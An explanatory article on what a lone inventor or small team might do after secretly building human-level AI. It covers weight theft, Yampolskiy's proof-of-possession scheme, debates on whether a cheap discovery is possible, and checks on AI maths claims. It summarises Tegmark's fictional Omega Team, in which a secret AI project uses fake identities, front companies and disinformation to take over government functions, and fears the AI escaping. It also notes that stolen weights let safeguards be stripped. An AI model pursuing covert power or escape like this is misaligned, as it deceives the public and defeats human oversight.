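# A transformative AI built by one inventor or a small team: secrecy, proof of possession and disclosure

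## What is the problem of the lone AI inventor?

The problem of the lone AI inventor is what one person or a small group should do after building human-level artificial intelligence before anyone else knows it is possible. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. The inventor has to decide whether to hide the system, prove that it exists, sell it, hand it over or publish it. Other people must judge whether to believe the inventor and what to do about a privately held system of this kind.

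The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described this scenario in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012). He thought a government agency or a large corporation was more likely to build such an AI, but he wrote the paper for the case where "garage inventors" build it. In 2015 he reprinted the argument in his book *Artificial Superintelligence* as a chapter titled "How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence So No One Else Can Steal It".

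That title also shows a looseness in the original, where Yampolskiy moves freely between human-level AI and superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. He assumes that a human-level machine could design a smarter one, which could design a smarter one still, and that this "intelligence explosion" would follow shortly after the first success. That may be right, but an inventor might also have a machine for years that is only as good as a competent professional, and that machine would already be worth stealing. Definitions of AGI also differ. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* sets a higher bar, a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

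### Why success would put the inventor in danger

Yampolskiy estimates that a true AI would be worth trillions of dollars, because it would make all further inventions for its owner. He also points to its military uses, from smart weapons to combat without soldiers. Anyone who understood this would have a motive to steal it.

Besides theft, he expects powerful parties to go after the inventor's freedom and safety, either to stop the secret from spreading further or to force the inventor to explain how the thing works. Better protection for the files does not remove the second motive. If the files are encrypted, or if a thief has copied a program that nobody else understands, the easiest way forward is to find the person who wrote it.

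His list of likely adversaries includes security agencies, government representatives, the military complex, multinational corporations, competing scientists, foreign governments and anyone else who grasps the value of the invention. He gives no cases and does not rank the adversaries, though they differ greatly in what they can do. A rival scientist can copy an idea, while a security agency may be able to detain its owner. The list does show how few places the inventor could turn for help, since it includes the state, which usually protects people under threat.

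Yampolskiy gives two motives an inventor may have for proving possession of a transformative AI. The inventor may want credit for the discovery without revealing the design. Or the inventor may face disbelief, which would be reasonable given the field's record of exaggerated claims, and may want to convince the sceptics all at once instead of demonstrating the system to each of them.

These motives belong to people in nearly opposite situations, since one fears that too many people will believe them and the other finds that nobody does. A reply to the forum question *What should an Einstein-like figure in Machine Learning do* gives a small real example of the second. Its writer claimed to have tricks on their own computer that trained small-data systems much faster than anyone else could. They had described talking to engineers at the big technology companies, who were not using the tricks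 and did not want them. Readers of the reply can't tell whether the tricks were any good, and presumably the engineers couldn't either.

Credit is a weaker motive. Bayesian Investor's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), a blog review of the 2015 book, compared the chapter to "a cute game" for somebody who cared more about a computer science class than about making money on the stock market or making sure the machine didn't destroy the world. Yampolskiy partly concedes this by calling his scheme the safest way to *obtain credit*, short of using the system covertly and claiming none. So the proof is only for an inventor who wants something that depends on being believed. That could be fame, but a fair price from a buyer or a hearing for a warning that human-level AI has arrived seems a much better reason to take the risk.

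Proving possession creates a risk of theft even if the proof works perfectly and keeps the design secret, because every party on the list learns that there is a design to steal. The inventor could stay anonymous, but would then find it hard to collect credit.

Yampolskiy assumes, "without going into details", that the inventor can keep others from getting at the system directly by obfuscating the code so that a reader cannot follow it, encrypting it, and hiding the owner's identity and the machine's location. He does not argue that these measures would hold against the adversaries he has just named. Their effectiveness depends a good deal on what the inventor is trying to hide.

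### Method, weights and access

"Stealing the AI" can mean taking any of three things, and an inventor can lose one while keeping the others.

The method is the idea, algorithm and training recipe from which somebody could rebuild the system. The weights are the numbers that a neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI, acquires in training. Together with the program that runs them, they make up the working system, and they can be copied like any other file. *Lock Down the Labs*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 *Situational Awareness*, says that a finished AGI will be a large file on a computer. Access is the ability to ask the system questions and see its answers without holding the weights or knowing the method.

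Suppose an inventor keeps the system on a single server, once had a partner, and has lent a friend a login.

- A burglar copies the weights. The burglar has a working human-level AI that evening, without knowing how to build another.
- The former partner remembers the training recipe and tells a rival. The rival has nothing to run yet and must first find the chips, the data and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes). After that the rival can build the system, improve on it and teach others to do the same.
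- The friend passes the login to a stranger. The stranger can use the system until the inventor notices and closes the account, and then has only the answers already collected.

The inventor can therefore withdraw access, more or less. Nobody can recall a copied file or make a rival forget an idea.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the product of months of engineering, data and computing, in a form that a competitor can run, adapt or resell at almost no further cost. *CloakLM* (2026) makes this point in proposing a way to disguise how weights are laid out in a chip's memory while a model serves users. Content limits and similar safeguards are often in the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so whoever holds the file can work on removing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would lack developers' legal, commercial and reputational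 reasons for keeping a model safe.

However, the same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a company that discovers the theft has reasons to keep quiet. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. That judgement is about organisations with security departments, whereas Yampolskiy assumes that one person in a garage has solved the problem.

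The method can leak in different ways from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, points out that such know-how is usually spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. An outsider can pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Weights are easier to contain, according to the paper, because their owner can gather them in one place and guard it. A lone inventor is probably better off than a company here, because fewer people know the method and there is no office chat. However, none of Yampolskiy's four measures does much about a partner who talks.

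Letting people use a model also leaks its abilities, though slowly, through distillation. Someone trains a new model on the original's answers, which copies part of its ability without access to the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage counts distillation among the weaknesses specific to AI and thinks it is hard to prevent without making the product less useful.

With human-level AI, the distinction between these possessions may also become less clear. If the system can design its own successor, as Yampolskiy supposes, someone who steals a copy can ask it how to build a better one, and someone with only a login might try the same. An inventor who lets others question such a system would have to control which questions it answers as well as who asks them.

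### The courses open to the inventor

There are roughly five things the inventor can do, and they differ mainly in how much leaves the inventor's hands.

1. Covert use. The inventor tells nobody and lives off what the system produces: trades, software, designs sold under other names. Only the products get out. Switching the machine off and saying nothing is the limiting case.
2. Proof without disclosure. The inventor offers proof of possession, meaning evidence that convinces others that a working system exists, ideally without giving them the system. Yampolskiy's own version is a test so large that no crowd of humans could have passed it in the time.
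3. Sale. The goods might be access by the question, a copy of the weights or the method itself, and any serious buyer will want proof of possession before paying.
4. Handing over to a chosen party, such as a government, a company or a group of safety researchers. The inventor gives up control and has to trust the recipient.
5. Publication of the method, the weights or both, to everybody at once, including everyone on Yampolskiy's list.

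Proof without disclosure relies on a few tools from cryptography and chip design. A commitment is a short published fingerprint of a secret file. It prevents the inventor from swapping in a different file later and reveals nothing useful about the file's content. An attestation is a signed statement by a protected chip about which program and data it has run. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. In the kind Yampolskiy describes, the prover hides each piece of a proof and the verifier picks pieces at random to inspect, so confidence grows with each check but never quite reaches certainty.

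An inventor can combine these courses or take one after another, but the order is mostly fixed, because an inventor can publish after a year of secrecy but cannot make the invention secret again after publishing it. Waiting is also risky, since the inventor's lead time, the interval before somebody else has the same capability, may be running out. The inventor usually cannot tell how much of it is left.

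The forum question *What should an Einstein-like figure in Machine Learning do* poses a milder form of the choice. It imagines an unknown researcher who can train neural networks 10,000 times faster than anyone else but does not have AGI, only something near the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The questioner all but rules out publishing the method, since that would put AGI within reach of any large project. The remaining options are to stay silent or to covertly help one laboratory, OpenAI, in the hope that a big lead would give it time to take care over safety. The plan to help OpenAI depends on the laboratory using its lead that way.

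### The Omega team

The best-known depiction of covert use is the fictional story that opens the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), which Nautilus excerpted as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A chief executive handpicks a group within his company, called the Omega Team, to build general AI. Their colleagues take them for harmless dreamers, but the members know they are not, and they believe that powerful governments would even resort to kidnapping to stop them or get the code.

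Their system, Prometheus, is at first good only at programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, on a cluster with no internet connection, and by two in the afternoon it has redesigned itself to a degree that astonishes them. That night they put it to work on Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, using thousands of accounts registered to invented people, and earn more than two dollars for each dollar of computing they rent. They then start an animation studio with invented suppliers in remote towns. The studio takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. They go on to create technology firms, all owned through intermediaries, then news channels, then political campaigns, and finally an alliance of companies that takes over most of what governments do.

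Secrecy constrains the Omegas at nearly every step. They stop at about $1 million a day on the task marketplace because earning more would attract attention. They avoid lifelike simulated actors for the same reason. They give up computer games, a huge market, mostly for fear that Prometheus would escape through the software, but partly because a curious player might take the code apart. When people begin to speculate that the studio has strong AI, the team pays for a disinformation campaign, which works fairly well.

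The story is weak evidence because Tegmark assumes that nobody on the team talks, that the machine improves itself over a weekend and that the lawyers never make a mistake. It is useful because it follows covert use of the AI to its end. The inventor who only wanted to stay safe needs money, then a cover story to explain the money, and after a few years a group that nobody elected is running the world. Tegmark leaves open what the group means to do with its power.

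"Inventor" here also covers a few people inside a company, like the Omegas, who alone know what they have built, because they face the same choices. Some writers think this form is more likely than a solitary inventor. The AI Futures Project expects that by default the first AGI will be a closely guarded secret for some months, during which only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams in an internal silo will know what the newest systems can do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* likewise says that a company could keep such a breakthrough hidden, and that doing so might be desirable. Such a group already has the chips and the money for salaries that a solitary inventor would have to find, but colleagues outside the group may start to wonder what the chips are for.

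## Could one person or a small team get there first?

Whether an inventor could build human-level AI without a company's chips and payroll depends mostly on how such AI turns out to work. Today's leading systems are large language models, programs that learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, and the best of them are very expensive to build. An inventor couldn't afford to build human-level AI if it is a bigger model of that kind, but success is harder to rule out if it needs a method that nobody has found yet.

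The physicist Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, made the fullest recent case for the second possibility in June 2025. He still believes much of what people who worried about AI a decade or two ago often imagined, which was that a small team's machine would go from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks. Most researchers now think that picture is very unlikely or already refuted.

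### The argument for a cheap discovery

Byrnes starts from what he sees as the limits of language models. They get most of their ability from imitating human writing, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge, but he thinks it leaves them without a good way to go further. He states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it at length.

His evidence that something else could work is the human brain. In his view the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. People invented farming, computers and rockets using brains with that same design, which has hardly changed since humans lived on the African savannah. So a fairly simple and very general way of learning exists, and neuroscientists don't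 yet know what it is.

Byrnes guesses, based on estimates of how much computing a brain does, that a human-level AI running at human speed would need something like one gaming graphics card, both for training and for use. That would be about a thousandth of the compute developers were using to train language models in 2022.

He also expects that once the new method does anything impressive, very little work will remain, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, before it is far better than people at almost everything. A method that cannot imitate human knowledge would look feeble until it could work things out for itself, and by then the hard part would be over. He compares this to AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to go well past it. Thirty person-years is six people working for five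 years, so if he is right, a small team could do the remaining work.

Few people would see it coming, because the method would be a niche subject that did not improve language models until shortly before it succeeded. Byrnes thinks the method would take at most two years to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence, and that this might happen within a single training run. He guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

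The brain is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but much weaker evidence that the first version anyone builds will be cheap. The claim about the graphics card is a guess based on disputed estimates. Byrnes's scenario also differs somewhat from Yampolskiy's. Byrnes expects the discovery to come out of openly published research, with tens of thousands of actors able to train such a system once the method is known. The inventor in his scenario would be whoever added the last piece and kept it secret, perhaps only briefly.

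In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he had never held a firm view of what language models could do but, if pressed, would have to admit surprise at how powerful they had become. He no longer says that they will "plateau", because chess engines also keep improving without turning into anything else. He accepted that they can write almost all the software people want day to day, though he had not yet installed a coding agent himself. He still thinks they cannot keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years, as human mathematicians did, because what they learn on the job does not lastingly change their weights. He illustrates this by imagining millions of models sealed in a box for thousands of years. Nobody can run that test, and language models could improve for a long time without contradicting him.

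### The argument that someone richer finds a worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known advocate of the opposing view. He argues that for most things, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If the thing is valuable, many people will be trying to build it, and one of them will sell the worse version first. A company that had gone for years without a sales department could suddenly multiply its sales by starting one, but competition leaves few companies in that position. A lone inventor of AGI would therefore need a brilliant idea whose cruder forms every well-funded group had missed.

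Christiano still gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden passage to far more capable AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His slow takeoff is also extraordinarily quick: the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. A fast takeoff could just as well happen inside a large company, in which case it would not help a lone inventor.

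The history of technology gives some support to Christiano. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The investigation found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Only ten of these were jumps of more than a century that clearly didn't fit any reasonable reading of the earlier trend.

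Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained such a large and clear jump. This is more like an upper bound than an estimate, because the researchers picked trends where they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and clear, leaving 4 of 50, or 8%.

The kind of trend seems to matter too. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the 6 that tracked how well a product did its main job. This fits Christiano's view, since buyers pay for performance and competitors constantly work on it, but six trends is a small sample. AI Impacts also found no jump of even ten years' progress in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when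 the program AlexNet won the main competition in 2012.

AlexNet, however, is an awkward example for both sides. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two gaming graphics cards, and it changed the direction of the whole field. Smooth progress doesn't show that large organisations were responsible for it. Christiano's argument makes it unlikely that an inventor would be decades ahead of everyone, but being one year ahead might be enough to create all the problems of the lone inventor.

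The ten clear cases in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, are also mixed. Most needed a state or a large company, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the intercontinental missile and the George Washington Bridge. The atomic bomb, the largest recent jump in kind, was thousands of times as powerful for its weight as earlier explosives, and the project behind it cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But Grace suggests that the persistence of one man, Cyrus Field, may have brought forward fast messages across the Atlantic by years. Field raised money and founded companies for five attempts at laying a cable, all of them made in public.

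Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are probably the closest match to Byrnes's story. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled them out at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later another ceramic worked at over 90 degrees. The jump came more from an idea than from spending. But researchers found the less impressive material first and learned from it where to look, as Christiano would expect.

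### How Byrnes answers

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have existed many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points out that although nobody has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, this doesn't show that the proof must be long.

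He agrees that a worse version will come first, but says nobody will care about it. A partial copy of the brain's method would do nothing that language models don't already do better, so it would attract neither money nor rivals. One commenter on the debate compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Another commenter pointed out that evolution could only keep changes that helped at the time, so the brain ought to consist of pieces that are useful separately.

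One of Byrnes's critics thinks developers would combine an early version of the new method with language models and sell the result. Byrnes doubts the combination would be any better than the language models alone. The critic also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero, estimating that going from a skilled human level to well beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. A company with a spare data centre could supply that much far more easily than someone with one graphics card.

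The critic's main objection is that early versions of a method usually waste computing power, and researchers take years to remove the waste. So more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with far more computing power should have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes thinks researchers would remove the waste while the method still looked irrelevant, because they don't like waiting a year for results. This seems to be the crux of the disagreement, and it is possible to put rough numbers on it.

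### What the computing would cost

OpenAI probably did most of GPT-4's training in 2022. The run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of GPT-4's size would take about 14 million chip-hours, or about 6,300 chips for three months. Renting the chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost around $40 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. In 2022, Christiano was already describing leading AI projects as billion-dollar efforts.

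A thousandth of that run is 2 × 10²² operations. Ten chips could do it in about two months for roughly $40,000, an amount many people could borrow. Forty chips could do it in the couple of weeks Byrnes has in mind.

Suppose the critic is right and the first working version is a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If Byrnes's figure is about right for a method as efficient as the brain, that version would need a training run about the size of GPT-4's. A small company with rich backers could perhaps afford one attempt, but a large laboratory could afford many and would probably succeed first. So the garage inventor could still lose even if Byrnes is right about the brain, language models and the existence of a simple method.

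Byrnes says that decades of work and billions of dollars have already gone into research on how brains learn. With so many groups searching, any particular small team is very unlikely to get there first, but it is more likely that some small team will, because there are many of them and a cheap method would let them all try. Having so many groups searching also makes it more likely that a second group is close behind.

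### Two recent results from very small teams

Recent work by individuals on ARC-AGI, a family of visual puzzles, gives both sides some support. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The model starts with a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, confirms the model's scores and lists the work as winner of the first paper award. Training took a little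 over two days on four H100s, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), which would cost about $600 at the same assumed rent.

Byrnes's argument predicts this sort of result, in which a small, unfamiliar design beats models with more than ten thousand times as many parameters. But the model only solves puzzles, and it needs to train on part of each one in advance. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that models of this type train on the example pairs from the puzzles used to test them, though not on the test grids. Each puzzle gets its own learned label, which is the only link between the examples and the test. A person needs no such preparation to solve an ARC puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) raises the question of whether the scores reflect general reasoning or a mixture of assumptions suited to the dataset and extra computing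 at test time.

The model also built on a cruder public one, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters and scored 5% on ARC-AGI-2 earlier the same year. Jolicoeur-Martineau was the sole author but worked at a Samsung laboratory in Montréal.

The small method was ahead of Google's best model on ARC-AGI-2 for a matter of weeks before the large laboratories far surpassed it. By early February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2%. Among the tiny models, a refined version in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reached 8.3%, and a related design with twice as many blocks and twice the training reached a reported 16.0%.

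The second result came from Johan Land, an independent researcher who built a system alone over several months. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which scored 72.9% on the organisers' non-public puzzles at $38.99 a puzzle. When the organisers announced the score in February 2026, it was the highest verified score, almost 19 points above the best single model.

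The system runs entirely on large laboratories' models. For each puzzle it collects up to 29 attempts, with 21 from GPT-5.2, 7 from Google's Gemini 3 and 1 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts work from text, some from a slightly distorted picture and some by writing a program. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts together and pick the two most likely answers. This often picks out a correct answer that only a minority of the attempts had found.

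Land therefore shows that one person can get more out of existing models than their makers had, but not that one person can build a rival to them. He depended on OpenAI's service, which was unstable at the time, and for the official run he had to use a mode that switched off the tools his program-writing attempts relied on. His suppliers were also about to overtake him. He reports that models released after his submission in December had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

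### Do AI agents favour the small team?

Land wrote his code with AI tools and used AI models to compare designs, and he says this worked well for one researcher building a complicated system. Byrnes's interviewer, a software engineer, valued his $200-a-month coding agent at about $20,000 a month, roughly what an engineer costs. That is one enthusiast's estimate, but even a tenth of that value would let three people attempt a project that used to need a department.

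Large laboratories have the same agents. They can use new models before anyone else can rent them, they don't pay retail prices, and they can run far more copies at once. They also own the chips needed to test what the agents propose. Agents therefore reduce a small team's shortage of engineers but not its shortage of chips. That helps the team most if ten chips are enough to show that the missing idea works, as Byrnes supposes. If it takes large runs to show which ideas work, agents will mainly give the laboratories more ideas to test.

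Agents might also make the discovery themselves, in which case the laboratories running the most copies would have the best chance. Byrnes doesn't expect this. He sees language models as useful research software that helps the person who has the idea. On balance, agents probably favour the large laboratories, but they also let a researcher who already has the right idea get it built without telling as many colleagues.

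### Three kinds of inventor

"One person or a small team" can mean three rather different situations, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

The first is a new method on cheap hardware. It works only if Byrnes is right about nearly everything, including how efficient early versions would be, and no result so far comes close to showing that he is. The Tiny Recursive Model shows that a cheap method can win briefly on a narrow test. This is probably the least likely of the three in the next few years, though nobody has a good way to rule it out. It would also be the hardest to notice, since a run of 2 × 10²² operations is far below the thresholds where AI laws begin to apply.

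A small firm that rents computing power would need a less extreme discovery, one that cuts the cost of AGI to tens of millions of dollars. Such a firm could exist, but it would have to persuade investors, and its cloud company would know how many chips it was using. It might also get only one or two attempts at a large training run. Renting finished models, as Land did, costs much less, but the suppliers could probably soon match any system built that way.

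The third case is a small group inside a large laboratory, like Tegmark's Omegas. It already has the laboratory's resources, so it needs neither a cheap method nor a breakthrough that others have missed. Christiano's argument hardly applies here, because a laboratory only slightly ahead of its rivals can still have a system that few of its staff know about. For the near future, this is the most plausible way for a handful of people to have human-level AI before the world hears of it. However, they would not own what they had built, and their employer would have the right to make some of the decisions that Yampolskiy leaves to the inventor.

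## How can the inventor prove the claim by what the system produces?

An inventor can prove a secret ability by using it in front of witnesses without explaining how it works. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians did this regularly. According to the Mathematical Association of America, a university teacher's reappointment and pay then depended on contests in which two people set each other problems. Scipione dal Ferro therefore shared the rule he had found for solving one type of cubic equation only with his family, colleagues and pupils.

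One of those pupils, Antonio Maria Fior, challenged Niccolò Tartaglia in January 1535. Each man wrote thirty problems. On 22 February they left the lists with a notary in Venice and agreed to hand in their solutions forty or fifty days later. According to the History News Network, the loser would owe a tavern dinner for every problem he failed to solve.

All thirty of Fior's problems came down to the one type he could solve, x³ + px = q in modern notation. According to a well-known treatise, no general rule for it existed. But Tartaglia had found the rule for himself on 12 February, and by his own account he solved all thirty problems in two hours. Tartaglia's problems were all of different kinds, and according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, Fior could not solve any of them.

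Fior had a valuable secret, but the contest made him look like a fraud because his rule covered only one type of problem and Tartaglia, his opponent, chose the questions. The challenge probably also gave Tartaglia a reason to look for the rule.

Tartaglia also saw that showing his solutions could reveal his method. According to the letters and conversations in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, the physician Girolamo Cardano asked him in 1539 for the thirty problems and their solutions. Tartaglia gave him only the problems, because he thought anyone clever who saw a single solved case would understand the rule. An AI's answers don't usually expose its method so directly, although a rival can train a new model on them.

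### The SuperCAPTCHA

Yampolskiy's scheme is a contest of this sort on an enormous scale. It starts from the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, such as a distorted word to read. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined it as a test that most people can pass and current programs can't.

They also defined "hard AI problem" precisely. An AI problem has a set of questions, a rule for drawing questions at random, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of humans must be able to answer correctly at a rate above a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if its success rate is at least δ and it takes no longer than a time τ on any question. The problem is hard if no current program can do this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.

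Whether a problem counts as "hard" therefore depends on what experts think at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues accept this, since cryptography also relies on experts agreeing that certain calculations are infeasible. But they add that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. When that happens, a website can switch to a new puzzle, but an inventor can't prove the claim by passing a test that a public program has just learned to pass.

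Yampolskiy wants a stronger test, in which the machine solves an "AI-complete" problem. Humans can solve such a problem, and a reasonably fast procedure can convert every other AI problem into it, so a machine that solved it could in principle solve them all. He suggests describing and explaining a random image in detail, writing a book as good as those of human authors, or writing a program that simulates human-level intelligence. The last task would require the inventor to offer as proof the kind of program they want to keep secret.

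People can solve AI-complete problems too, so the test has to rule out a crowd of humans. Yampolskiy does this by setting more work than all of humanity could finish in the time allowed. Suppose the whole test needs 50 billion hours of human work and the answers arrive in one hour. The world's population, which he puts at 7 billion, could supply only 7 billion hours of work in that time, so humans could not have produced the answers.

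In his second example, the system describes 100 billion random images in two minutes. That is about 14 images for each person on Earth, or 8 seconds an image. A person could write a one-word label in that time but not a detailed explanation, so the example works as proof only if the graders insist on detail.

The inventor would also struggle to produce this volume of work. Doing 50 billion hours of work in an hour takes 50 billion copies of a human-speed AI, or fewer copies running faster. Even at Byrnes's estimate of one gaming card per copy, the test would need 50 billion cards. Yampolskiy assumes that faster hardware can always close the gap, but a real inventor would have to settle for a smaller test that excludes only the people they could have hired in secret. It might also help to set a task that a crowd cannot easily share, such as writing one consistent novel in two minutes, rather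 than one that a million people can divide up, such as working through a pile of images.

### Checking a sample

Nobody could read 100 billion descriptions, so Yampolskiy has human graders pick pieces of the answer at random and compare them with what a person would have written. If a share f of the pieces is bad, n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the answers were bad, the probability that 60 checks would all pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Sixty clean checks are therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of the answers are bad. Equally good evidence that fewer than 1% are bad takes about 300 clean checks. In a test this large, the number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of answers, so a few hundred graders are enough.

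The inventor must fix all the answers before the graders choose which to check, for instance by publishing a commitment. Otherwise a few hired experts could write good answers to only the chosen questions. The graders also have to recognise bad answers. If they miss half of them, the same 60 checks will all pass about 22% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by having a program generate each question together with its solution, but Yampolskiy can't do that for books and explanations.

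His scheme is not a true zero-knowledge proof, because every answer a grader opens is a sample of the system's work. He also proposes that the inventor could let the AI design future tests, which no sceptic should accept.

### When someone else's model gives the answers

In 2012, a machine that could describe any image and write at length would have astonished people. Commercial models now do both, though people disagree about how good their novels are, and hardly anyone takes image descriptions as proof of human-level AI. Either these tasks were never AI-complete, or graders would accept work well below the standard the theory requires.

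Ruling out human labour therefore no longer rules out the easiest way to cheat, which is to pass the questions to another company's AI. Something like this seemed to happen in September 2024. Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI writing company called HyperWrite, announced a model named Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He said he had made it by training Meta's free Llama model to notice and correct its own mistakes, using data from a partner, Sahil Chaudhary. His claim was close to the lone inventor's, that a tiny team had beaten the rich laboratories with one cheap idea.

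Outside testers downloaded the weights and got much lower scores than Shumer had published. He blamed a faulty upload and gave some of them access to a private online version, which did better. Users then probed that version and reported signs that its answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including that it seemed to drop the word "Claude" from its replies. Shumer apologised within a week of the announcement. Chaudhary denied ever serving another company's model and later blamed a bug in the testing code for some of the inflated scores.

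Whatever the explanation, the testers could determine what the weights did because they had them. When they could only query a server, they had to guess what was producing the answers.

An inventor whose system was far better than any model available to rent would be in a stronger position, because a weaker model couldn't have supplied the answers. The lead would have to be large, because a combination of existing models can outperform each of them. Land openly combined other companies' models to do this on ARC puzzles, but someone less honest could have presented the result as a new invention.

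### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Some answers can be checked without graders. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but a computer can check them almost instantly by multiplying them together. If no person or available model can find an answer but any computer can check it, others hardly need to rely on the inventor's honesty.

Mathematics has many such problems because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, in the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They fell into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming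 Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Only some of the results came with a proof that a computer could check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported such proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, about a third. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported them for about 42% of the main results. The two figures may measure different things, and OpenAI had also promised to add more of these proofs. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's notes, which warn that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

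OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Three withdrawals out of 722 papers may understate the error rate, because readers had not checked a random sample and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable,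 and some to contain possibly serious errors.

Even the role of OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians was unclear. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

Human experts did study one of the most important results closely, and they had worked through its proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that a certain function has no zeros to the right of a line at 1/2. The model's "quasi-Riemann" result is weaker and rules out zeros to the right of 7/8.

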